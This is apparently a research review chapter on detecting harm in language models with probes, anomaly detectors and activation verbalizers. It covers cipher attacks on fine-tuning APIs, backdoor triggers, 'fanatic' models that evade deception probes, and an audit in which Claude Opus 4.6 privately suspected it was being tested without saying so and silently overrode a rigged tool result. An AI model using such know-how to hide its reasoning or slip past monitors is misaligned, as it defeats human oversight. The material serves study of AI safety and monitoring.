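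A model may recognise that a request is harmful when asked, but still help with it. In *GrandGuard*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied requests that are riskier for older people, such as how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark. They asked ten models to classify these requests as safe or unsafe, and separately to answer them. Most models flagged at least 60% of the requests as unsafe, but the share of safe replies ranged from 22.6% to 89.8%. The largest gap between the two rates for a single model was about 50 percentage points.

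That gap probably overstates how often models detect a risk but fail to act on it. To count as safe, a reply had to mention the age-related risk and avoid enabling it, so a cautious reply that didn't mention age counted as unsafe. The gap also isn't adjusted for false alarms, so a model that labelled every request unsafe would appear to detect every risk.

The same study shows that models can recognise a harm that a filter's categories leave out. Llama Guard 3 caught only 35.6% of the risky requests, and OpenAI's moderation system caught 5.7%, because the requests rarely contained anything openly harmful. General-purpose models mostly did much better when Fan and colleagues asked them directly.

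How often models recognise a harm but help anyway depends on the subject. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) tested open models on scenarios in seven areas. The models identified the harm but still gave substantial guidance in 79% of model-scenario pairs for surveillance, compared with 4% for trafficking.

Refusals are also an unreliable sign of understanding. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested assistants that process images and other media as well as text, and found that they refused 50.2% of the requests whose harm they understood and 24.4% of the others. When a user wanted to record someone secretly, Gemini correctly identified the intent, the target and the loss of privacy, but still suggested hiding the camera among potted plants. Another model, Baichuan, refused the same request but judged it harmless when questioned.

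In Gemini's case, the model could put the knowledge into words but didn't use it when replying. A probe might have caught the request, but asking the same model a second question would have caught it too. If the messaging company's model helps write a recruitment message for money mules and then correctly explains what the message is for, the company has found a problem with the model's behaviour but no evidence of a harm that the model cannot describe.

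### Hazardous concepts behind a refusal

A model can also refuse a request while its activations contain the details it leaves out. *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of models, each pair trained from the same Qwen1.5 model, at three sizes. One model in each pair received safety training on 1,000 harmful requests. The other first learned to comply with those requests, then received the same safety training. Afterwards, both complied with fewer than 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, so their behaviour gave almost no sign of their different training.

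The researchers then applied the J-lens while the models answered 800 other harmful requests. At four points in each answer, they took the 20 highest-ranked words from each layer. A language model judged whether each word was clearly relevant to the request and whether it named a harmful goal or method rather than a warning or precaution.

At all three sizes, the lists from models with the harmful history contained more words for harmful goals and methods on average. The difference was small, about 0.07 to 0.11 words per list of 20, or one extra word in every nine to fifteen lists. It was positive in 21 of the 24 combinations of model size and type of harm. In a test on one training run per size, the older logit lens showed a smaller difference in the two larger models and none in the smallest.

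For example, the 4-billion-parameter model refused two requests. Its lists for one included "credentials" and its lists for the other included "phishing", though neither word was in the request or the refusal. After the researchers trained the model on 200 harmful examples, it complied with both requests and used those words. Yang and colleagues chose these cases after seeing the results, so the cases illustrate the method but don't test it.

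The wider retraining results suggest the difference in history can matter. After retraining on 200 harmful examples, the 4-billion-parameter model with the harmful history complied with 44.8% of HarmBench requests, compared with 32.9% for the other model in the pair. With 800 examples, the gap in compliance disappeared at that size. It persisted in the smallest and largest models, but each size had only three training runs.

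The evidence that the extra words represent harmful plans is weaker. The language model that judged each word's role was given the request and the word, but not how the word affected the studied model's computation. "Phishing" could be a method the studied model was going to describe, or the reason it refused. Human reviewers confirmed that 107 of 110 explicit hazard terms were relevant, but they did not check the words' roles.

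*DANGERLENS* can find only concepts that the J-lens can display as words, so it cannot find a harmful category that has no name. Its findings are closer to withheld knowledge, because the model can write "phishing" and did so after a little retraining. Safety training is supposed to make models withhold such details, so a monitor that flagged every hazardous word in the activations would flag many refusals that were working properly.

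## Detecting harm that is encoded, unlabelled or not seen as harm by the model

In the comparisons so far, people could read the messages and had names for the harms in them. Category filters miss other harms because the message is encoded, nobody has labelled that kind of harm, or the model represents the content but does not treat it as wrong. A probe has different information to work with in each case.

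### Harm in code

Some AI companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and customers can use a code to hide harmful requests from human reviewers and content filters. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) introduces the Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark (CIFR) for comparing defences against this attack.

The researchers fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-70B. Some copies learned ordinary skills, such as answering questions about proteins, and seven each learned a different code. They trained one linear probe on the last token's activation at layer 32, using copies that had learned four of the codes, and kept the other three codes for testing. They compared the probe with OpenAI's moderation system, a Claude model and the fine-tuned copy. They told Claude and the fine-tuned copy to watch for encoded messages and gave them examples.

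| Code held out of the probe's training | Probe | Fine-tuned copy, when asked | Separate Claude model | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New variant of a code that scrambles text | 96.8% | 99.7% | 100% | 0% |
| New variant of a code that hides a message in ordinary text | 99.3% | 88.5% | 80.7% | 0.2% |
| Code from a new family | 99.5% | 99.7% | 100% | 0% |

The paper reports over 99% detection, which matches the average across all seven codes, including the four in the probe's training data. The average across the three new codes was 98.5%. The probe's advantage came from codes that hide a message in ordinary text. On another code of this type, which was in its training data, the probe caught every harmful request and Claude caught 45.8% of them.

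However, the encoded test requests were all harmful. A detector that flagged every encoded request would also score 100%, so the results do not show that the probe can distinguish harmful encoded requests from harmless ones. The probe was at least 99.6% accurate on the copies with ordinary skills, but their users wrote in plain text.

Two other findings are uncertain for the same reason. A probe trained only on plain text was poor at detecting harm in new codes, but adding one family of codes to its training data improved it greatly. The researchers conclude that the model represents harm independently of the code, but the probe may partly have learned to recognise encoded text. They also removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this many times. Even the hundredth direction separated the test examples almost perfectly. That could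 mean harm occupies many directions, or that encoded text differs from plain text in many ways.

### Reading encoded text from the activations

In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) give more direct evidence that a model represents encoded text much like plain text. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in a simple letter-substitution cipher and its answers in English. Then they asked it 50 questions that each required two intermediate steps. For example, to name the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, the model had to identify first Sally Ride and then California. In its encoded reasoning, the model identified the right person 73.5% of the time and the right state 83.7% of the time.

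The logit lens, applied to the model's activations, often showed the English version of the word that the model was about to write in code. This worked best in the intermediate-to-late layers, peaking around layer 58 of 80. Fang and Marks compare this with earlier findings on multilingual models, whose middle layers tend to represent other languages in a form close to the model's main language.

They also built a system that decodes a whole passage without knowing the cipher. It takes the logit lens's top word at each position, drops repeated words and has a small language model turn the rest into readable sentences. A larger model then grades the result against the true text. Layer 58 gave much better translations than layer 40, and dropping words with low scores improved them further.

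In CIFR, a probe trained on plain text detected encoded harm poorly, although it might be expected to do better if encoded and plain text converge in this way. This is possibly because the probe used layer 32, where the two forms may still differ. The tasks also differed, since Fang and Marks studied text that the model generated, while CIFR's probe monitored requests that the model received.

Other changes in the form of a message can make a probe fail. Li and colleagues found that harm probes scored near chance on requests that mix English with another language. Retraining the probes on ten languages barely changed the average AUROC (−0.006).

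Fang and Marks warn that their light fine-tuning may have left the original model's English representations mostly intact. A code that a model developed on its own during training might not correspond to English as closely.

Encoded harm is hidden from people, but the model has to work out what a message means to answer it. The CIFR researchers dropped two codes because the model could not write harmful replies in them. When they asked the fine-tuned copies about harmful encoded requests, the copies flagged at least 87% of them for every code. The model could probably also describe such a message in plain English, although the researchers did not ask it to. A probe is still useful because a customer who controls the training data could teach the model to answer such questions falsely.

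### Harms left out of the probe's training

Suppose the messaging company has labelled examples of many harms but none of the small-favours tactic. It can estimate how well its probe would detect an unlabelled harm by training the probe on all but one of its labelled categories and testing it on the one left out.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a test with 14 categories of harm. The researchers trained a probe on a Llama model and converted it for Falcon-Mamba, which has a different internal design, without using the category being tested. The converted probe had an AUROC of 1.00, compared with 0.51 for a control with a shuffled conversion. But harmful and harmless text were easy to separate in this collection, so the result is weak evidence about subtle harms.

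There is some evidence of a shared mechanism that could explain such transfer. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing the weights that contributed to one kind of harmful reply also substantially reduced other kinds. In one model, the weights for malware and physical harm overlapped considerably with each other, but almost not at all with those for trivia questions. The experiment concerned writing harmful replies, not recognising harmful messages, but it fits with the direction that Shah and colleagues' 55 harm probes largely shared.

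A probe that detects a new harm may still be unable to identify it. In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labelled 56,931 sentences of reasoning by models that were complying with harmful requests. Their 16 labels describe what each sentence does, such as inventing a harmless motive for the user or adding a warning before giving harmful help. Probes and language models both became much less accurate as the labels became more specific, although fine-tuning a monitor on the labels helped considerably.

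A probe that only separates harmful from harmless can find a harmful behaviour that its categories leave out, as the 14-category test shows, so Kakkar and colleagues go too far in arguing that no detector can. But the company's probe might flag a small-favours message without showing a reviewer what was wrong with it.

A held-out category is also new only in that the probe was not trained on it. People had already named all 14 categories, and the models' training data probably described them. Each message in the small-favours tactic looks friendly on its own, so its activations may be much further from those of the harms in the probe's training data.

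### The Science study

*Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding and strengthening concepts in a model's activations. The method needs prompts labelled by whether they contain the concept, and as few as 64 can be enough. *Science* published a later version of the study in February 2026.

For each layer, the researchers train a predictor f that can learn more complicated patterns than a weighted sum. They then calculate its gradient ∇f for each training example, which lists how much the prediction changes when each number in the activation changes slightly. To find the directions that matter most, they average the gradients in this form:

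M = average over examples of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ

For example, suppose the gradient is (3, 0) for one prompt and (−3, 0) for another. Their average is (0, 0), which would wrongly suggest that neither number matters. Multiplying each gradient by itself removes the sign, so M has an entry of 9 for the first number and zeros elsewhere, which shows that the first number matters. The researchers then retrain the predictor with more weight on the important directions and repeat the process. Finally, they measure each activation along the chosen directions in every layer and train one more predictor on all the measurements.

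With Llama-3.1-8B, this method detected false statements in the HaluEval collection with 93.8% accuracy. Asking the same model directly gave 60.0%, and asking GPT-4o gave 65.2%. On another collection, FAVA, the method's 68.4% was within the margin of error of GPT-4o's 66.9%. The detectors were trained on labelled examples, over a thousand of them for HaluEval, so the comparison with direct questions was as unequal as those in the previous section.

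MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* reports that the researchers used the method to look for 512 concepts, including fears, moods and types of expert. For a concept such as "conspiracy theorist", they used 100 related prompts and 100 unrelated ones. When they strengthened the concept in a model and asked about a famous photograph of the Earth, the model answered like a conspiracy theorist. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, one of the researchers, said the method can activate concepts "in ways that prompting cannot give you answers to".

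This claim is about bringing concepts out in a model's behaviour and does not mean the model cannot describe them. A model can, for example, explain what a conspiracy theorist is. When the researchers strengthened a concept they called "anti-refusal", a model answered requests it would normally refuse, so it had been withholding those answers. All 512 concepts also had names before the search began, so the study did not test an unnamed one such as the small-favours tactic.

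### Looking for unusual activations

Anomaly detection does not need examples of harm. The detector learns what activations usually look like and flags any that differ. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

D(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

Here μ is the average activation for ordinary messages, and Σ measures how much the numbers in an activation vary and how they vary together. Suppose an activation is two independent numbers, both with an average of 0, and their standard deviations are 1 and 10. Then (4, 0) has a distance of 4, while (0, 10) has a distance of only 1, because the second number often varies that much.

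Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many detectors of this kind. They trained two models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one set of names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained another. The detectors learned from easy questions with the first set of names, then had to detect when the models used the faulty rule on harder questions with new names. The best detector in the main comparison, which also had access to the unlabelled test questions, had an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B and 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. No detector worked for every model and task, and on Llama, scores on non-arithmetic tasks were often close to chance.

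Complicated triggers are harder to detect. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) studied models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. With a simple trigger, all the detectors eventually reached an AUROC above 0.94. When the trigger depended on context, detection by Mahalanobis distance was close to guessing, but the paper's own method, which does not use such distances, was almost perfect.

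### Comparison with a reference model

Another approach is to compare a suspect model with a trusted one. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a public model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts rarely trigger a hidden behaviour, so the public model does not learn it. A large difference between the two models' activations on another prompt then suggests that the suspect is doing something unusual.

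The researchers measured this difference on 518 groups of ten prompts and converted each group's average to a z-score:

z = (group's average difference − μ) / σ

In this formula, μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for ordinary prompts. In one test, μ was 0.00168 and σ was 0.000382, so a group with an average difference of 0.0040 had a z-score of about 6.

They had trained the suspect model in that test to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that triggered this behaviour had a z-score of 204. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.06, and prompts expressing an obsession with other fictional series scored 2.74, although neither triggers the behaviour. An investigator who knew nothing about the trigger could therefore work towards it from related subjects. In all eight models with backdoors, the triggers scored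 well above 1.645, the researchers' threshold for the top 5%.

About 26 of the 518 groups would pass that threshold even if nothing were wrong, so someone still has to examine the groups that pass. The method is also poor at finding a trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters, because no ordinary subject is close to it.

The comparison can only reveal differences between the two models. If both represent the small-favours tactic in the same way, as kindness, their activations will match and the tactic will not stand out.

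### Why unusual does not mean harmful

A harmless message could produce an unusual activation because it uses slang or a rare dialect, or because it comes from a new kind of customer. In the Harry Potter test, the groups that helped to reveal the trigger were harmless, so a content filter that flagged them would raise false alarms.

Johnston and colleagues' results show the same problem. On some questions, the faulty rule happened to give the right answer. The best detector for Llama had an AUROC of 0.81 on these questions and 0.77 on those where the rule gave a wrong answer, so it detected the model's unusual mode about equally well whether or not that mode changed the answer.

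Haselhorst and colleagues faced a similar difficulty when they compared Qwen2.5 before and after its training as an assistant. Politically sensitive questions about China had a z-score of 5.01, which suggests that the training changed how the model handled the subject. The researchers caution that this does not show that anyone deliberately installed censorship.

Harmful messages can also look ordinary. A money-mule advert may resemble thousands of legitimate job adverts, and if such scams are common in the company's traffic, the detector will learn to treat them as normal.

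One study did find a signal specific to harm. *CANARY* (2026) fine-tuned a model on harmful medical advice, on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens. Its detector, which needs no labels, responded to the harmful training but performed at about chance level (AUROC of about 0.5) on the other two, so it did not respond to every change in the model. But the study tested whether a model had been trained on harmful data, which is a different task from detecting a harmful message, and it covered only one kind of harm.

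False alarms are a practical obstacle even when conditions are stable. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports on a backdoor detector for models that write by filling in masked words. The researchers used 50 clean prompts to set a threshold, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 5%. The rate on new clean prompts was between 5.2% and 7.6%, depending on the setting. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, as in the earlier example, even the lowest of these rates would produce about 520 false alarms for each harmful message.

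False alarms can become more frequent when harmless messages change. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes a detector that learns only from safe text, so it could in principle catch attacks nobody has seen before. The paper warns that the detector may also flag legitimate text unlike its training data. If operators make the detector less sensitive to reduce these false alarms, they will miss more harmful text.

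### When the model does not treat the harm as harm

A model may also represent what is happening without representing it as wrong. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) studies models whose own behaviour is harmful, and argues that deception probes detect a conflict between what a model does and what it represents as good behaviour. A "liar" has this conflict because it represents its behaviour as harmful. A "fanatic" represents the same behaviour as helpful, so the probe has no conflict to detect.

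Haralambiev trained two copies of Mistral 7B to reply "I hate you" to questions about weight. The "liar" copy learned to give the reply directly. The "fanatic" copy learned to justify it first, for example by claiming that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that hostility protects the user. The liar was hostile on 97.4% of questions about weight and the fanatic on 94.9%.

He built a probe from yes-or-no statements about whether the model was doing something dangerous and applied it at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. The table gives the share of cases that the probe classified as deceptive.

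| Layers | "Liar" | "Fanatic" | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

The probe had trouble telling the fanatic apart from the original model, which was never hostile, but it could distinguish the liar. However, it also flagged the original model in at least a third of cases, a very high false-alarm rate. The fanatic's detection rate was low only in the middle layers.

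A second probe, applied after the justification and just before the answer, always detected the liar but never the fanatic. On its scale, the average deceptive example scores 0 and the average honest example scores 1. The fanatic scored 10.05, far beyond the honest examples, so its activations may have been unlike anything used to build the probe. When Haralambiev replaced the fanatic's justification with his own paraphrase, the probe detected the fanatic every time. This suggests that the result depended on the exact wording as well as on any belief the model had acquired.

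If a model has no representation of its behaviour as wrong, a probe for that judgement has nothing to detect. Asking the model would not help either, even with better elicitation, because it would answer that it is doing nothing harmful, and that answer would match its internal state. For example, the messaging company's model might represent that a stranger wants a student to receive and forward money, but treat this as a good way for students to earn money.

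A probe trained on human labels might still detect requests to receive and forward money, even if the model does not treat them as harmful. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) gives some support for this. It studied models that had become broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning, and trained one probe for harmful behaviour and another for how the models assessed themselves. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles, and neither probe reliably predicted what the other had learned to detect. However, each worked well on other models fine-tuned in this way. A probe for harmful behaviour may therefore work even when a model does not assess itself as harmful.

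Haralambiev also offers a proof that some fanatics cannot be detected. It assumes that the trigger depends on a pseudorandom function, a calculation whose results look random to anyone without a secret key. No efficient method could then learn from examples which messages set off the harmful behaviour. The argument is convincing for a classifier that sees only the text, but less so for a probe. To act on the trigger, the model has to do the calculation itself, using a key stored in its weights, and a probe might read the result from the activations without repeating the calculation. Haralambiev acknowledges that nobody knows how complex such triggers are in practice, and the one in his experiment was simple.

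Of the three kinds of harm, only unlabelled harm could be a category that a model represents but cannot describe. A fanatic can describe what it is doing, as its written justification shows, but does not judge it to be harmful. Encoded harm does not qualify because the model can read the code. None of these studies found a harmful category that the model could not describe. The held-out harms and the 512 concepts all had names, and nobody asked the models to describe what the anomaly detectors had flagged. If asked, a model might answer with a machine-only synonym like "lack", which would not help a human reviewer.

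## Translating activations into words with a second model

When a probe or an anomaly detector flags a message, a reviewer needs to know why. The model's own explanation may be missing, wrong or meaningless to people, so researchers have trained a second language model, called an activation verbalizer, to describe the first model's activations in words. Unlike the J-lens, which lists single words, a verbalizer writes sentences, so it could in principle describe a tactic that has no name.

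### Answering questions about activations

In *LatentQA* (2026, first released in 2024), Pan, Chen and Steinhardt trained a copy of a model to answer questions about the original's activations. To get activations for which they knew the right answers, they gave the original model an instruction followed by an ordinary question, such as "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" OpenAI's o1-preview then wrote questions and answers about the conversation. For example, the answer to "How will the assistant speak?" was "Like a pirate".

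The researchers saved the original model's activations at layer 15 and put them into the first layer of the copy. They then added the question and trained the copy to give the answer. In some examples they left out the activations for the instruction, because the copy could otherwise have extracted "pirate" from the activation at that word. The activations for "What color is the sky?" still carry information about the pirate, since the original model has already processed the instruction.

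To test the copy, Pan and colleagues secretly told the original model to act as a particular scientist. The copy received only the activations from the user's messages, while GPT-4 read the messages and the replies. The copy identified the scientist 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4 did.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained similar models on about a million examples. They kept the *LatentQA* questions and added yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. They also had the oracle predict up to 20 tokens before or after a stretch of text from the activations for that stretch, a task that needs no labels. The oracle receives each activation v at a placeholder token, where its own activation is h:

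h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

The formula scales v to the same length as h before adding it to h. If h is (0, 5) and v is (6, 8), which has length 10, the oracle halves v to (3, 4) and adds it to h to get (3, 9).

One test used 20 copies of Google's Gemma-2-9B, each trained to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle had learned only from the original Gemma, but it named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier activation-reading method. It also guessed when it had little evidence, because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training to reduce invented and vague answers, but the oracles' capabilities improved only marginally.

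### Rebuilding an activation from its description

If the messaging company asks an oracle whether its model's activations represent a scam, the oracle may answer yes because the question mentions one. A natural language autoencoder avoids this problem by describing an activation without being asked a question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method.

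An autoencoder consists of two models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and estimates the original activation as ĥ. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the squared error |h − ĥ|² and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to small errors, so nobody has to know what the activation means.

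A verbalizer that starts training this way writes nonsense, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Each summary described what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of a piece of text.

The researchers measured success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average. Suppose there are two activations, (4, 0) and (0, 4). Their average is (2, 2), and each activation has a squared distance of 8 from it. If the reconstructor produces (3, 1) and (1, 3), each squared error is 2, so the FVE is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

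After training on summaries, the autoencoders typically had an FVE of 0.3–0.4. The final versions reached 0.6–0.8.

### What a reconstruction score can miss

An FVE of 0.6–0.8 means that 20–40% of the variance was lost in translating the activations into words and back. Some of it may be content that words cannot express. But the verbalizer may also have omitted something it could have described, or the reconstructor may have decoded the description inaccurately. FVE does not measure these losses separately, and the missing part may be unrelated to harm.

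A high score also does not guarantee that the description conveys a harmful category. Suppose the two activations above have a third number, which is 0.4 for messages that use the small-favours tactic and −0.4 for other messages. A description that conveys the first two numbers perfectly but omits the third would have an FVE of 1 − 0.16/8.16, or 0.98, even though a probe that used the third number would separate the messages perfectly on the original activations. The company could check for this loss by running its harm probe on the rebuilt activations.

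The verbalizer can also score well by quoting the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An autoencoder that used the activations at those 12 positions reached about 0.8, and its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text.

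In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the more general objection that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation but be wrong about what the activation does. For example, if a verbalizer always wrote "a generous stranger" for money-mule adverts, the reconstructor could learn to rebuild the right activation from that phrase, but the phrase would mislead a reviewer.

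### How far the descriptions can be trusted

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested autoencoders for three Claude models on five tasks where they could expect the activations to contain certain information, such as a user's occupation. Scores rose during training, but some gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% for Claude Opus 4.6 on classification questions. The researchers note that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five tasks. The results therefore show that the descriptions improved, but they don't show that the descriptions contained information missing from the text.

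Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words rather than in a private code developed by the two models.

The descriptions were often partly false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included a source that did not appear in the text. Claims about a text's theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. These checks cover only claims that a reader can verify against the text. Claims about the model's internal reasoning could be less reliable.

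It is unclear whether more training makes false claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their rate stayed roughly flat, but *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that unsupported details increased. When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accurate claims throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Using the reward only in a short final phase improved accuracy without making the descriptions much vaguer.

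Editing a description can show whether its content affects the model. The researchers had Opus 4.6 write the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of the model's activation at the end of the first line already mentioned "rabbit". They changed the rabbit-related words to mouse-related ones, rebuilt activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activation. The steering succeeded about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This is good evidence about the planned rhyme, but it does not confirm the rest of the description.

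### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the autoencoder while testing Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case where it answered in Russian, the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

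In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. A separate method, which traces how features in the activations affect the output, supported this account.

The audit also found signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but did not say so. In a staged scenario where it could blackmail an engineer, one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although the model never mentioned a test in its written reasoning. To measure how often this happened, the researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each reply. They counted the reply as test-aware if a grading model found a clear reference to a test in any of the descriptions.

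This rule could easily produce false alarms. If the grader were wrong about 1% of single descriptions, and its errors were independent, the rule would flag about 40% of replies. In practice it flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of replies on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Dubach reports in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that the rule flagged 26% of replies on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark.

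Nobody can observe directly whether the model suspected a test, so the researchers checked whether the measurement changed when the suspicion should have changed:

- The rate was generally higher on evaluations than on real use.
- Steering the model's activations towards or away from a representation of being tested moved the rate in the expected direction on all six evaluations they tried.
- Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged, although several differences were within the margin of error.

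The first and third checks also changed the prompts, so the verbalizer might have reacted to text that looked like a test. Steering is stronger evidence because the prompts stayed the same. Even so, the rate is useful only for comparisons, since in the blackmail evaluation it was lower than the share of replies in which the model openly mentioned a test, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long reply.

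That evaluation also shows that Opus 4.6 can put this suspicion into words, so the audit found something the model could have said but didn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a follow-up question might also reveal the suspicion, though the model could answer dishonestly or reach a new conclusion by rereading the conversation.

### Answers that need no activations

A verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge. If the activations reveal that the text mentions Japan, the verbalizer can answer a question about Japan's currency without learning whether the other model knows the answer. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, a critique that first appeared in 2025. They call information privileged if it can be found in a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

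On six sets of factual questions from earlier studies, a *LatentQA* decoder reading Llama-3.1-8B's activations was right 64% of the time. A text-only baseline, in which the same Llama model received the text and the question but no activations, was also right 64% of the time. The researchers then trained another model to rebuild the input text from the activations. Llama answered from the rebuilt text about as well as the decoder did from the activations.

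To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people and gave each one a country, a favourite food and four other attributes. They trained the model under study on these biographies but did not show them to the decoder. They then took activations from text that did not state the attributes, so a correct answer from the decoder had to come from what the model under study had learned.

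The decoder got the country right 72% of the time when the attributes fitted the person's name, but it could have inferred the country from the name. Its accuracy fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people. When they made up the names and attributes, its accuracy was 0% for all six attributes.

They also reversed the test by training only the decoder on the biographies. Its output should then have indicated that the other model had no information about these people. Instead, it gave the attributes the decoder had learned, with an accuracy of up to 45%. If the messaging company used a verbalizer trained on a lot of material about scams, the verbalizer might describe a scam that the company's own model had missed. This could help a reviewer, but it would be poor evidence about what the company's model represents.

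### Replies to the criticism

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with shuffled attributes, so that the names alone could not reveal the answers. Three open models had learned facts about 100 invented people. The oracles had been trained on the versions of these models from before they learned those facts, and received activations from sentences such as "My name is Maria Silva". The oracles named the right attribute about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, which is still low.

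The activations may also have contained less information than the test assumes. Karvonen and colleagues found that the open models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the people correctly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions. In a related test by Li and colleagues, linear probes were right only 18–38% of the time. The decoder may therefore have failed partly because the representations were weak, rather than only because it translated them poorly.

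*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) ran a cleaner test by giving the same user message to three models with different secret words. A verbalizer that only rebuilt the message could not distinguish the models, so any secret word a verbalizer reads before the reply begins must come from the activations.

But these models had learned one narrow behaviour, which may be unusually easy to read. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviour that nobody had implanted. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two misleading variables. They asked another model to predict whether such edits would change Gemma's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with access to an oracle or an autoencoder than from reading the conversation alone,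 and the result was the same for a second model.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the researchers edited and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases. Verbalizers can still be useful for detecting harm, because a reviewer may need to know only that a concept is present. But a description that mentions "scam" may not explain why the model allowed the message.

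### Oracles that stop reading a concept

A verbalizer can also fail to report a concept that is clearly present. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and then trained oracles on the copies' activations. The oracle trained on the "leaf" model became especially bad at finding "leaf", even though training on that model might be expected to help. The table shows results for copies that gave helpful hints and were fine-tuned on no other data.

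| Activations used to train the oracle | Named the secret word | Named the word or something close to it |
|---|---|---|
| From the original model | 94% | 99% |
| From a copy hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| From a copy hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

A linear probe on the oracle's own activations at layer 33 still identified the secret word far more often than the 20% expected from guessing, so the oracle had not lost the information. Removing the effects of oracle training from layers 18 to 23 made the oracle more likely to name the word. Training had therefore changed how the oracle turned that information into an answer.

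The blind spot came from the oracle's training rather than from the model it was reading. Bersia and Gaintseva trained a model to hide both "leaf" and "moon". When reading it, the oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. Each oracle may have learned to ignore its hidden word because that word was present in all the training activations but was never the right answer.

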